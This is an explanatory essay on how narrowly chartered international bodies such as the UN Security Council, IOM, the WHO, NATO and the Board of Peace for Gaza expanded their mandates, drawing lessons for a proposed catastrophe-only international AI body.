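# Mandate creep in narrowly chartered international institutions and its lessons for an AI body limited to preventing catastrophe

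## What a mandate is and how it can grow

States create international organizations, usually by treaty, to do things they cannot or would rather not do separately. Each organization has a mandate, which is the set of tasks and powers that states have given it. The founding treaty, often called a charter or constitution, normally sets out this mandate. The United Nations has a very broad mandate that includes war, human rights and economic development, while other organizations have one job, such as getting mail across borders.

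Mandate creep is the expansion of a body's activities beyond its original task without a formal amendment to its charter. Governments worry about it because a state that joins a body with a narrow task may later have to answer to one with a wide task. Several current proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give an international body a catastrophe-only mandate, meaning authority over AI confined to preventing very large-scale harm, and would leave matters such as privacy, copyright and employment to national governments. A government deciding whether to sign would want to know how likely that limit is to last.

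A catastrophe-only body would be a minimal institution, meaning one chartered for a single narrow purpose, with everything else left to states. In *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society?* (2005), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas describes a minimal institution for the whole world. He takes up Immanuel Kant's project of a lawful order among nations and considers its chances no worse than in 1945 or 1989. Habermas regards a world state as neither desirable nor feasible, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *The Crisis of the European Union*. He proposes three tiers instead. The top tier is a world organization, a reformed UN, whose only tasks are keeping the peace and protecting basic human rights. It has no army of its own and depends on member states, which keep their monopoly on force. In the second tier, states and regional blocs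 such as the European Union negotiate over the world economy and the environment, which CounterPunch's *Habermas on the Three Tiered Model of Global Governance Without World Government* (2022) quotes him as wanting to govern "even without a world government". National governments form the third tier.

Habermas limits the top tier, a world organization, to acting against wars of aggression and crimes against humanity. People everywhere can agree that these are wrong, so a body that acts only against them needs little further democratic backing. Questions of who gets what divide people, and he thinks only bodies with much closer ties to voters can settle them legitimately. On this view, the organization's authority comes from its narrow mandate, and it would lose its justification if it drifted into economic policy. This reasoning bears on any minimal institution, though critics doubt that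 human rights are a narrow subject.

Every narrow mandate needs a trigger term, a charter phrase that must apply before the body may act. For the UN Security Council the phrase is "threat to the peace", and for an AI body it might be "catastrophic risk". It matters who decides whether the phrase applies, because a body that interprets its own trigger term in effect sets its own limits.

### A fisheries inspectorate

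Suppose twelve coastal states share a cod stock and sign a treaty to stop overfishing. The treaty creates an inspectorate whose only task is to verify that vessels keep to their quotas. Inspectors may board a vessel when they suspect "a threat to the stock". They weigh the catch, compare it with the logbook and report any mismatch to the vessel's home government. After some years, the inspectors notice that captains who falsify logbooks also tend to confiscate their crews' passports and work them twenty hours a day. The inspectors start recording this. Later they ask to see employment contracts and sleeping quarters, and they add a chapter on labour to the annual report.

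This is widening, because the inspectorate has taken on a new subject. Deepening means using stronger or more intrusive means for the same purpose. If the inspectors had instead put a tracking device on every vessel, boarded without notice and won the power to detain captains, they would still only be counting cod, but they would be a much greater burden on captains. Widening and deepening can happen together, and one can lead to the other, since inspectors who can board without notice will see more of how crews live. But a promise that a body will stay narrow covers only widening, not deepening.

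The labour checks also show the difference between a body's formal scope, the subjects its legal texts assign to it, and its operational scope, the subjects its staff work on in practice. The inspectorate's formal scope has not changed, because the treaty still mentions only catches, but its inspectors may now spend a quarter of their working hours on labour conditions. Formal scope can also exceed operational scope, as it would if the treaty had also told the inspectorate to count drowned seabirds but nobody had ever budgeted for it. Someone who read only the treaty would miss the labour checks and, in the seabird case, credit the inspectorate with work it never did.

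Finally, the twelve states could have adopted a protocol adding labour conditions to the treaty. National parliaments would have ratified it, and a state that disliked the change could have refused. The inspectorate's role would have grown just as much, but it would be odd to call an open treaty amendment creep. The difference is consent, which comes in degrees. Twelve ministers might endorse the labour checks in a communiqué without amending the treaty. This would still be mandate creep because the charter's text would be unchanged, but it would be very different from staff acting without their governments' knowledge.

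The idea has a military ancestor in "mission creep", a term that came into general use in 1993, during the American and UN intervention in Somalia. The earliest example in Word Spy's dictionary entry for the term dates from that year and concerns troops who had come to protect food aid and were now rebuilding houses, digging wells and setting up police forces. An official history published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff records that the American regional commander, General Joseph Hoar, was warning his superiors of "additional mission creep" by that September. The phrase may be slightly older. *The Problem of Mission Creep* (Kvernbekk, Bøe-Hansen and colleagues, 2020) notes that the Merriam-Webster dictionary dates its first appearance to 1991.

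Military writers soon found that the phrase covered several different things. In 1998 the analyst Adam Siegel divided it into four categories, which The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control* summarizes. Task accretion is the accumulation of tasks that turn out to be necessary for the original objective. Mission shift happens when forces adopt tasks that expand the mission. In a mission transition, the objectives themselves change without anyone quite saying so, and in a mission leap, somebody explicitly decides to change them. Task accretion is a useful category for international bodies too. An inspectorate that hires translators to read foreign logbooks is doing something new, but nobody would say its mandate had grown.

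### Why bodies grow

Scholars have offered several explanations, and they point to different culprits.

The oldest explanation is that the problems themselves cause mandates to grow. Ernst Haas, a political scientist who studied European integration in the 1950s, argued that cooperation in one sector creates difficulties that states can solve only by cooperating in neighbouring sectors. He called this spillover. His example was the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, the six-member body from which today's European Union descends. Governments that pooled coal and steel soon had to deal with transport rates, taxes and wages, because all of these affect the price of steel. The fisheries inspectors encountered spillover when they found that forced labour and false logbooks came from the same ships. Europe is an imperfect example of mandate creep, however, because its governments took most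 of the large steps by signing new treaties.

A second school looks at the staff. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's *Rules for the World* (2004) treats international organizations as bureaucracies with authority and a culture of their own. Staff define the problems, and they tend to define them in ways that call for more work by their own organization. They need not be cynical to do this. A fisheries inspector who has seen a locked cabin will sincerely believe that the inspectorate should deal with it, and the extra work also helps justify the inspectorate's budget if cod stocks have recovered and the budget is up for review. A research project at the Graduate Institute, *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics*, set out to test the same explanation for the move of three UN agencies, including the World Health Organization (WHO), into bioethics. Its hypothesis was that entrepreneurial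 officials recruited experts and interest groups to their cause.

Other scholars doubt that staff can get far alone. They see states as principals, which delegate tasks to a body and can reward or punish it, and they argue that a body grows because a principal, usually a powerful one, wants it to. If the largest importer of cod among the twelve states has strict labour laws, its own fishers will want inspectors to enforce similar standards on competitors. Growth that looks like the work of ambitious officials may be driven by a large state that could never have got the same change by treaty.

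Nearly every account of mandate growth includes a crisis. A vessel sinks with its crew locked below deck, the public demands action, and the inspectorate is the only body with boats in the area. Governments that would have spent ten years negotiating a labour convention approve the inspectorate's new work in a week. A crisis explains when a mandate grows better than it explains the direction of growth, which also depends on what proposal someone has ready.

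Kreuder-Sonnen and Tantow, in *Crisis and Change at IOM*, show how these causes can combine in a real organization. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) and its predecessors began by helping to resettle Europe's post-war refugees. For decades the organization mostly handled the logistics of migration for governments that asked for it, and one historian described it as little more than a better travel agency. It now also provides front-line emergency relief and works on issues such as climate change. Kreuder-Sonnen and Tantow trace the turn to the Gulf War of 1991. The end of the Cold War had loosened old arrangements, IOM's leaders were willing to take on emergency work, and the United States enlisted the organization for it. In each later emergency, IOM similarly stepped into a gap, and member states either invited it or accepted its role afterwards, which made the next expansion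 look natural. The chapter follows this pattern through the Libyan civil war of 2011 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

They conclude that ambitious staff and powerful states are compatible explanations, and that the sharpest breaks come when staff want to expand and the strongest member backs them, openly or tacitly. They also point to two features of IOM's design. It has a very small core budget and depends on money for particular projects, which gives it a financial reason to find new ones. Governments also never gave it a body of international rules to oversee, so it is freer than the UN refugee agency to take on unrelated work. An inspectorate with a fixed budget and a treaty to verify would lack both features. IOM is also a single case that drew attention because its growth was so dramatic, so it is good evidence of how creep happens but poor evidence of how often it does.

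The explanations make different predictions. If spillover is the main cause, bodies should expand into subjects closely tied to their original one, and a body whose subject has few such ties should not expand. If staff are the cause, bodies should expand when their original work is running out. If powerful states are the cause, expansion should follow those states' interests and stop when they object. A single case will usually fit more than one explanation, so telling them apart requires comparing many organizations.

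### Fear of runaway bodies

States know this and design international bodies accordingly. In *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations* (2012), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman calls their predicament the "Frankenstein problem". A new organization is useful only if it has enough authority to act, but once it has that authority, no single state fully controls it. Its members could rein it in together, but they seldom all agree, and without unanimity the organization can often carry on. Guzman argues that states' efforts to avoid this problem explain much of the landscape of international organizations, including why there are so many, why their scope varies so widely, and why states guard the power to make binding law much more closely than the power to issue non-binding statements.

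Guzman argues that states, unlike Victor Frankenstein, take precautions and "may even be taking too many". If so, international bodies typically fail by being too weak, and concentrating on creep makes this worse, because each new safeguard against growth also reduces their ability to do their jobs. Guzman mentions the WHO's campaign against smallpox, a disease that in its last hundred years killed more than three times as many people as all wars combined. A WHO too weak to run that campaign would not have threatened any state's sovereignty, but it would have failed at its job.

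As a theory of design, this argument shows why states would want to keep international bodies narrow and weak, but not that they succeed. Guzman quotes José Alvarez, another scholar of international organizations, on bodies that outgrow their original mandates and gain influence their creators had not foreseen. States can be too cautious when they found a body and still see its mandate creep later. An overly cautious charter may even encourage creep, if members find the body too weak for a new emergency and let it improvise.

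### What the law allows

When somebody objects that an international body has exceeded its mandate, lawyers turn to two doctrines, one that favours growth of the mandate and one that limits it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has set out both in advisory opinions.

The first way a mandate can grow is through implied powers. In 1948, after a series of attacks on UN personnel, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring an international claim against the state responsible, as a government can when a foreign state injures one of its citizens. The UN Charter doesn't address this, but the court held in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that the UN could. It reasoned that the UN has to send people on dangerous missions, and that they must be able to rely on its protection because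 they would not be independent if they had to depend on their own governments. The UN therefore had to have the power to claim on their behalf. Under the court's general rule, an organization has its written powers and also those given to it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The opinion also ties an organization's rights and duties to its purposes as "developed in practice", which leaves room for change over time.

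The American judge, Green Hackworth, dissented. He argued in the *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* that the UN has only "delegated and enumerated powers", and that a new power can be implied only where it is needed to exercise one that the Charter expressly grants. The difference matters to anyone drafting a narrow charter, because on Hackworth's test a short list of powers keeps a body small whatever its purpose. On the majority's test, which became the law, a body's implied powers depend on its purpose, and a large and urgent purpose will make many powers essential.

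The second doctrine, speciality, keeps this from ending in unlimited power. In 1993 the WHO's assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the use of nuclear weapons would be illegal, given its effects on health and the environment. The Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three (International Court of Justice, 1996). It held that international organizations "do not, unlike States, possess a general competence" but have the powers that states gave them to promote particular common interests. The WHO may study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare to treat the victims. But the injuries, and the measures needed to treat them, would be the same whether or not the attack was legal, so the question of legality was outside the WHO's powers.

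The WHO's argument was stronger than this suggests. No health service could cope with a nuclear war, so the only effective response is to prevent one, and clear law might help do that. The judges replied that the WHO could take only those preventive steps that fall within its listed functions. They added that the UN itself deals with force and disarmament, and that an agency free to take up any subject affecting its objectives would hardly be specialized. Any body charged with preventing something will be tempted to reason as the WHO did, because almost everything has earlier causes it could try to address.

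A majority of members had voted for the request, but the judges held that correct voting procedure cannot validate an act that is ultra vires, meaning outside a body's legal powers. By the same reasoning, the fisheries inspectorate could not gain authority over labour law by a vote.

Speciality has limits as a safeguard. It restrains widening but does little about deepening. The 1996 opinion quotes an older ruling, on the commission that governed shipping on the Danube, that a body with a special purpose may exercise its functions "to their full extent" unless its statute restricts them. Speciality also works only if somebody brings a case. The WHO's overreach came before the judges only because the WHO had asked them a question, and ordinarily each organ is the first judge of its own jurisdiction. Finally, settled practice can weaken the safeguard, because under the general law of treaties,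 practice that shows the parties' agreement counts in interpreting the text. The judges looked for a settled practice among WHO members of treating the legality of weapons as part of its work, and found none. An inspectorate that had checked crews' contracts for fifteen years, with all twelve governments reading the reports and paying the bills, would have a much stronger case than the WHO had.

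## The UN Security Council and the meaning of "threat to the peace"

For eighty years, the UN Security Council has decided for itself what counts as a "threat to the peace," a term that triggers its powers. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The states that founded the UN in 1945 gave the Council one subject, international peace and security, along with the power to impose sanctions and authorize war.

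### What the Charter leaves open

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The Council must respect the UN's purposes and principles, but these include human rights and economic cooperation as well as peace, so they rule out very little. Before the Council can adopt enforcement measures, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", as the United Nations explains in *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*. Article 41 then allows it to order all member states to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties with a target. Article 42 allows it to use armed force if it considers that such measures would fail or have failed.

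A finding under Article 39 also lets the Council act on a state's domestic affairs. The United Nations Charter forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which contains Articles 39, 41 and 42. The Council can therefore act on a coup, normally a domestic matter, once it calls the coup a threat to the peace.

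The founders left these terms undefined on purpose. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Bolivia and the Philippines proposed listing the acts that would count as aggression. Most delegations disagreed, because any list would have gaps that an aggressor could exploit and automatic triggers might push the Council into acting too early, so they left the decision entirely to the Council. Belgium proposed letting a state under pressure from the Council ask the International Court of Justice whether its essential rights were at stake, but that proposal also failed. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, the Court said that it has no power of judicial review over the UN's political organs and held that Article 24 gives the Council general powers beyond those the Charter lists.

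"Threat to the peace" is the loosest of the three phrases in Article 39 because it can apply before anything has happened. For more than four decades the Council seldom used it. In *Just War or Just Peace?* (2001), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman counted 24 resolutions before 1990 that cited Chapter VII or used its terms, out of 646 in all. By 1993 the Council was adopting that many every year, and in many years since then about half of its resolutions have cited Chapter VII. Before 1990 the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only two countries, Southern Rhodesia from 1966 and South Africa, through an arms embargo, from 1977. White minorities ruled both, so even the deadlocked Cold War Council sometimes treated the way a government ruled its own people as part of a threat to others.

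### Famine and a coup

On 31 January 1992, soon after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Council held its first meeting of heads of state and government. The British prime minister, John Major, chaired it and issued a statement, document S/23500, on behalf of all fifteen members. They declared that the absence of war between states does not by itself guarantee peace, and that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability had become a threat to peace and security, as was the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

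A presidential statement requires the agreement of every Council member and does not bind states. The leaders also left the non-military problems to the UN membership as a whole, working through "the appropriate bodies". They had stretched the meaning of "threat to the peace" without claiming any new power for the Council. No leader blocked the text, though China's premier, Li Peng, used the meeting to oppose interference in other countries' affairs in the name of human rights.

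The Council soon applied the wider meaning to Somalia, where civil war had destroyed the government and armed groups were stealing food meant for starving people. In resolution 794, of December 1992, it found that the "magnitude of the human tragedy" was itself a threat to international peace and security. This finding was new because it did not depend on any effect abroad. When the Council condemned Iraq's repression of its Kurds in April 1991, it had pointed to the refugees crossing Iraq's borders. In Somalia, acting under Chapter VII, it authorized a US-led force to use "all necessary means", its usual formula for military force, to make relief work safe.

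The vote was unanimous. Members who worried about intervention, including China, settled for wording that called the situation unique and the response exceptional. Zimbabwe's delegate warned that even a unique solution to a unique situation sets a precedent.

In March 1993 the Council went further with resolution 814, also unanimous and under Chapter VII. It replaced the American-led force with one under UN command and told the new force to disarm the militias, help refugees return home and support the rebuilding of the police, the civil administration and the economy. This widened the mandate to rebuilding a state and deepened it by letting UN troops disarm Somalis by force. In June, militiamen killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers. The hunt for those responsible led to the battle of October 1993 in which 18 American soldiers died, and the United States announced that it would leave. In February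 1994 the Council removed the force's coercive tasks, and the last UN troops left in March 1995.

This contraction had effects beyond Somalia. In April 1994, as the genocide in Rwanda began, the Council cut its force there from about 2,500 troops to 270. The Council had lost its willingness to act, but it had not narrowed the meaning of "threat to the peace", and that July it stretched the term again.

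The new case was Haiti, where soldiers had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. The Council had imposed an oil and arms embargo in 1993. In resolution 940 it found a continuing threat to peace "in the region" and, again under Chapter VII, authorized a multinational force to remove the military leaders and bring Aristide back. Haiti had no civil war and was not fighting its neighbours, and the Council had never before authorized force to restore an elected government. The Council again described the situation as unique. Twelve members voted in favour, and Brazil and China abstained. Mexico, Cuba and Uruguay did not have seats on the Council but spoke against the resolution at the meeting, and Mexico's delegate denied that the crisis threatened international peace.

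### Laws for every state

Until 2001 the Council dealt with particular situations, however loosely it defined them. On 28 September 2001, after the September 11 attacks, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which declared that any act of international terrorism is a threat to international peace and security. Under Chapter VII it ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of terrorists and refuse them safe haven. It set no end date for these duties and created a committee to monitor compliance.

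Much of this came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified by then. In a single evening, the Council made some of the treaty's main obligations binding on all the other states. The law article *Interpretation of Article 39* says this was the first time the Council treated an abstract phenomenon as a threat, and reports that some scholars regard this resolution and its successor on weapons, resolution 1540, as lawmaking. No member of the Council objected in the days after the attacks.

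Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace. It required every state to pass laws keeping these weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, and to control their export. In an open debate before the vote, India, which was not a member of the Council, complained that the Council was taking on legislative powers over other states. Pakistan, which was a member, doubted that fifteen states could legislate for the rest, and wanted assurances that the reference to Chapter VII did not authorize force against states that failed to comply. The sponsors gave those assurances and added a clause protecting existing arms-control treaties, and Pakistan voted in favour.

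Resolution 1540 is the Council's nearest precedent for a catastrophe-only rule. It has a narrow subject and aims to prevent mass death, yet it imposes requirements on every country's criminal law, customs controls and laboratory security. The Council gave the committee that oversees the resolution a term of no more than two years, but has repeatedly extended it, most recently until November 2032.

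In September 2014 the Council found in resolution 2177 that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security. About 130 states sponsored the text, more than for any earlier resolution, and no member voted against it. The resolution called on governments to lift travel bans and send doctors and equipment, but it did not cite Chapter VII or impose any obligations. This was the Council's widest use of the trigger term yet, but it carried almost no power, which helps to explain the lack of opposition.

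The Council's response to Covid-19 showed that such a step need not lead to another. The pandemic killed far more people, but the Council did not respond until July 2020, largely because China and the United States disagreed about mentioning the World Health Organization. In resolution 2532 it called the pandemic "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement that carries no enforcement power.

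Ambitious staff cannot explain much of this growth in the Council's mandate, because the Council has almost no independent bureaucracy and diplomats from the member states draft and adopt the resolutions themselves. Nearly every expansion followed an emergency, and the permanent members either wanted it or did not care enough to stop it.

### Courts and an ombudsperson

Judges have twice examined the limits of the Council's powers. In 1993 the Council used Chapter VII to create a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, although the Charter does not mention such courts. The tribunal's first defendant, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create it. The trial judges declined to review the Council's decision, but the appeals judges did so in October 1995.

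The appeals judges rejected Tadić's challenge but held that the Charter does not place the Council above the law. They considered a "threat to the peace" more a political than a legal concept, but said the Council's discretion still has to stay within the UN's purposes and principles. They did not need to find the exact limit, because an armed conflict was plainly under way in the former Yugoslavia. They added that even a purely internal conflict could be such a threat, given the Council's settled practice and the common understanding of UN members. They found the power to create a court in Article 41, whose list of measures they read as examples.

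The judgment held that the Council is subject to legal limits, but it also widened the Council's discretion. The judges relied largely on the Council's own practice, so each contested finding that states accept makes the next one easier to defend. They also owed their posts to the decision they were reviewing.

The Council faced a harder challenge from outside the UN. From 1999 it imposed sanctions on the Taliban, and later on people it linked to al-Qaida. A committee of Council members kept a list of names, and every state had to freeze the assets of anyone on it. This deepened the Council's mandate, because the purpose was still to stop terrorism but the Council was now punishing named individuals, who had no hearing or means of appeal. In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets.

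Kadi sued in the EU's courts and lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it could test Council measures only against the most basic rules of international law. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It annulled the EU regulation as it applied to Kadi because the EU had violated his rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The judges stressed that they were reviewing an EU law, not a Council resolution, but in practice a government that obeyed the Council could now lose in its own courts.

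The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an ombudsperson to examine requests from people who wanted to leave the al-Qaida list. From 2011 a recommendation to remove a name took effect automatically after 60 days unless the whole committee rejected it or a member referred the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review. The ombudsperson covers only that list, which now includes Islamic State, and people on the Council's other sanctions lists have weaker recourse. Kadi's case led the Council to use its power more carefully, but it did not address what counts as a threat, which states could contest only through the Council's own votes.

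### The climate veto and the limits of deadlock

Britain first brought climate change to the Council in 2007, despite complaints from developing countries that the subject belonged to the General Assembly and the climate treaties. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger put forward a resolution asking the UN to account for climate-related security risks in its work on preventing conflict, and the secretary-general to report within two years. The draft did not rely on Chapter VII and would have imposed no sanctions. More than 110 states sponsored it. Twelve members voted for it, India voted against, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. India argued that the UN climate convention was the proper forum, and Russia objected to turning a scientific and economic issue into a political one.

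Although the veto kept climate change out of the Council's formal scope, the subject still entered some of its operations. Nine members ran a joint climate and security initiative in 2025, and an informal expert group visited the Chadian part of the Lake Chad Basin that December, according to the *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organization that tracks the Council. By then the United States was opposing the subject too, and often succeeded in removing the words "climate change" from Council texts.

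The same publication shows a wider deadlock. The Council adopted 57 resolutions in 2021, 46 in 2024 and 44 in 2025, the fewest since 1991. The total for 2026 was not yet final in early December. Members adopted 84% of resolutions unanimously between 2014 and 2023, but only 61% in 2025. In 2024, permanent members cast eight vetoes on seven drafts, the most since 1986.

Deadlock reduces the number of decisions the Council takes, but it has not narrowed the range of subjects the Council takes up. In 2025 the Council endorsed a new body to govern Gaza and authorized a "Gang Suppression Force" for Haiti, and it has held meetings on artificial intelligence since 2023. China and Russia had misgivings about both the Gaza and the Haiti resolutions but abstained rather than veto them. The veto stops a new subject only when a permanent member cares enough to use it.

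The veto also makes past expansion of the Council's role hard to reverse. Resolution 1373 has no end date, so ending its obligations would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could block. The Council did cut back some of its work in 2025, because the United States wanted it to do less and money was short. It dropped two of the tasks of its mission in Colombia at American request and extended its force in Lebanon for a final time, until the end of 2026. The UN began cutting peacekeeping spending by 15%, and the United States alone owed $2.37 billion to the peacekeeping budget.

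### The Board of Peace

The Board of Peace for Gaza is a recent and extreme example of widening. In September 2025 President Donald Trump published a 20-point plan to end the war there, which included the Board, chaired by Trump. The Council endorsed the plan on 17 November in *Resolution 2803* (2025). It found that the situation in Gaza "threatens the regional peace", authorized a temporary international force and welcomed the Board as a transitional administration to run the territory until the Palestinian Authority had reformed enough to take over. The Council did not cite Chapter VII, but it authorized the force to use "all necessary measures" and allowed the Board to take on "any such additional tasks as may be necessary" to carry out the plan.

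Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained. The UN press release *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025) records that several supporters were uneasy. Slovenia asked for clear terms of reference for the Board. China called the text vague about the Board's structure and composition, and Russia said it should not become a "fig leaf" for American and Israeli experiments.

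Two months later, in January 2026, the United States invited about 60 states to join the Board and sent them its charter. The charter, published in the Times of Israel (Magid 2026, *Full text*), does not mention Gaza or the UN.

| | Resolution 2803 (November 2025) | The Board's charter (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Gaza | "Areas affected or threatened by conflict" |
| Task | Temporary administration and redevelopment under the 20-point plan | "Peace-building functions", which the charter does not define |
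| Duration | Until 31 December 2027, unless the Council acts | Ends after every odd-numbered year, unless the chairman renews it |
| Oversight | Written report to the Council every six months | The chairman is the final authority on what the charter means |
| Palestinians | A Palestinian committee runs daily services, and the Palestinian Authority later takes over | No mention |

The charter names Trump himself as chairman, not the president of the United States, so he can stay in the post after leaving office. Board decisions need the chairman's approval. States serve for three years at a time unless they pay more than $1 billion in the first year. Every member must agree to changes to the chapters on membership, governance and money, but two-thirds of the members, together with the chairman, can rewrite the Board's mission.

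Even so, the Board's wider purpose brought it little additional power. Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026), a legal analysis of the charter, notes that the Board cannot compel its members or anyone else to act. It can rely on the Council's authority in Gaza, but it could not send troops anywhere else without another Council resolution or the host state's consent.

This is mandate creep by the definition used here, since the Council never amended resolution 2803, but it does not look like the slow drift of the fisheries inspectorate. The Board's most powerful member wanted a global organization and wrote one into the charter before the Board had started its original job in Gaza. The Board had no staff who wanted more work, and it had not run out of things to do there. The Council made the expansion easier by endorsing a body whose charter it had not written.

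Many governments responded by staying out. In Davos on 22 January, 20 states, including the United States, signed the Board of Peace charter (Kohut, Maślanka and colleagues, 2026, *Trump's Board of Peace*). By 10 February, 27 of the invited parties had accepted, 20 had not decided and 11, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, had refused (Kolarz, 2026, *Countries React to Invitations to Join the Board of Peace*). Trump had withdrawn Canada's invitation. None of the Security Council's other four permanent members had joined.

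France, Portugal and the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, objected to the widening of the Board's mandate itself, and the widening cost the Board members it might otherwise have had. Axios's *Macron declines to join Trump's Gaza peace board* (2026) reports a French official saying that the charter went beyond Gaza and raised major issues for the principles and structure of the UN. Kallas wanted the Board "limited to the UN Security Council resolution" (Rose, *Europeans say they can work with Trump's Board of Peace*, 2026). In February she complained that the resolution had set a time limit, given Palestinians a say and referred to Gaza, whereas the charter "makes no reference to any of these things" (The New Arab, *US-EU clash erupts over Trump's Gaza Board of Peace*). Portugal also indicated that it might work with a Board that kept to the Council's mandate.

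The 27 acceptances are weaker evidence that states wanted a global Board. Kolarz found that most of the states that accepted mainly wanted good relations with Washington or feared losing aid if they refused. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Qatar and others already involved in the peace process gave reasons related to Gaza.

Although its charter is global, the Board of Peace has not expanded its work worldwide. Its website still describes it as a coalition for peace and reconstruction in Gaza, and it has struggled even there. According to Wisdorff's briefing for the European Parliament, *The Board of Peace* (2026), donors pledged about $17 billion in February, but by July they had paid out very little and the Palestinian committee was still stuck in Egypt. In June the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the Board would become a non-governmental organization, which critics saw as a way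 to avoid congressional oversight. In an essay for The Washington Institute that month, also titled *The Board of Peace* (2026), Ghaith al-Omari argued that the Board had minimal chances of a global role unless it could show progress in Gaza.

In its second report to the Council, in November, the Board warned that there would be "no road map to return to" if the ceasefire collapsed (Lee and Amiri, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza*, 2026). A source close to the Board told i24NEWS that it would "return the keys to the UN" if Israel did not help to remove Hamas from power (*Board of Peace threatens to return Gaza oversight to UN*, 2026). Israel later signed an agreement on the status of the international force, which the Board's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, said opened the way to a first deployment (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*).

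Both of the Board's mandates come up for renewal at the end of 2027. Under the January charter, Trump can extend the global mandate alone if he does so by 21 November. Extending the Gaza mandate would take a new Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

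## NATO after the Soviet Union

Members of the Security Council expanded its work by interpreting a vague phrase broadly, while members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) expanded their alliance's work by acting outside a much more precise one. Twelve states founded NATO in 1949 to defend one another, chiefly against the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, NATO forces had never fired a shot in combat. Over the next twenty years they fought in Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya, and the members never amended the treaty to cover these operations.

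### What the treaty promises

In Article 4 of *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), members agree to consult whenever any of them believes that a member's territory, independence or security is threatened. The threat can come from anywhere, and members don't have to act after consulting. In Article 5, the alliance's central promise, members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them "in Europe or North America" as an attack on all, and each agrees to help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include force.

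Under Article 6, Article 5 covers members' territory in Europe and North America, all of Turkey, and members' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. It also covers members' forces, ships and aircraft in that area and in the Mediterranean. The Falkland Islands lie far south of this area, so Britain could not invoke Article 5 when Argentina invaded them in 1982.

Members have been careful with the treaty's wording on the territory it covers. The original text (United Nations, 1949) did not mention Turkey, so members added it through a formal protocol in 1951. The text also covered Algeria, then part of France. After Algeria became independent, NATO's governing council simply noted, in January 1963, that the clause on Algeria no longer applied.

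Other parts of the treaty are looser. In the preamble the parties "seek to promote stability and well-being in the North Atlantic area". The treaty has no expiry date, though any member can ask for a review after ten years and leave after twenty.

### New tasks under the old treaty

NATO's leaders made most of their changes in Strategic Concepts, documents that set out the alliance's tasks and military approach. Every member government has to agree to a Strategic Concept, but parliaments do not ratify it.

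NATO leaders wrote in the Strategic Concept they adopted in Rome in November 1991 that the threat of a full-scale attack on all European fronts had gone. They expected trouble from instability in central and eastern Europe instead, and they mentioned terrorism, the spread of weapons and interruptions to vital supplies. For these wider risks they pointed to consultation under Article 4. They also wrote that members' rights and obligations under the treaty "remain unchanged" and that none of the alliance's weapons "will ever be used except in self-defence".

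The second assurance lasted little more than two years. From 1993 NATO aircraft enforced a no-fly zone that the Security Council had declared over Bosnia, where Yugoslavia's collapse had led to civil war, and NATO ships enforced an arms embargo in the Adriatic. NATO's first shots in combat brought down four aircraft violating the zone, according to *NATO's Role in Peace Operations* (Godwin 1998), a thesis by a US Air Force lawyer. In 1995 NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces, and after that December's peace agreement it took over peacekeeping from the UN. It did all this although nobody had attacked a member. Godwin found nothing in the treaty that provided for such work and urged members to amend it so that NATO could run peace operations on its own authority, but they did not.

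Kosovo was a bigger step, because NATO acted there without the Security Council's authorization. On 24 March 1999 it began bombing Yugoslavia to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanian majority. Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution allowing the bombing, so NATO governments did not put one to a vote. Russia then proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing, but only three of the Council's fifteen members supported it. An independent commission later judged the war illegal but legitimate. After 78 days of bombing, Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces, and a NATO-led force moved into Kosovo with the Council's authorization.

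NATO's leaders met in Washington for the alliance's fiftieth anniversary during the second month of the bombing. There they approved *The Alliance's Strategic Concept* (1999), which added crisis management and partnership to NATO's list of tasks. Crisis management included "non-Article 5 crisis response operations", meaning military action when nobody has attacked a member. Governments would approve these operations case by case. The leaders dropped both of the 1991 assurances but still described the alliance's purpose as "enduring". The Concept formalized what members had been doing for several years. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, observed at the time that the air strikes in Bosnia and Yugoslavia suggested NATO was already willing to act outside its own territory.

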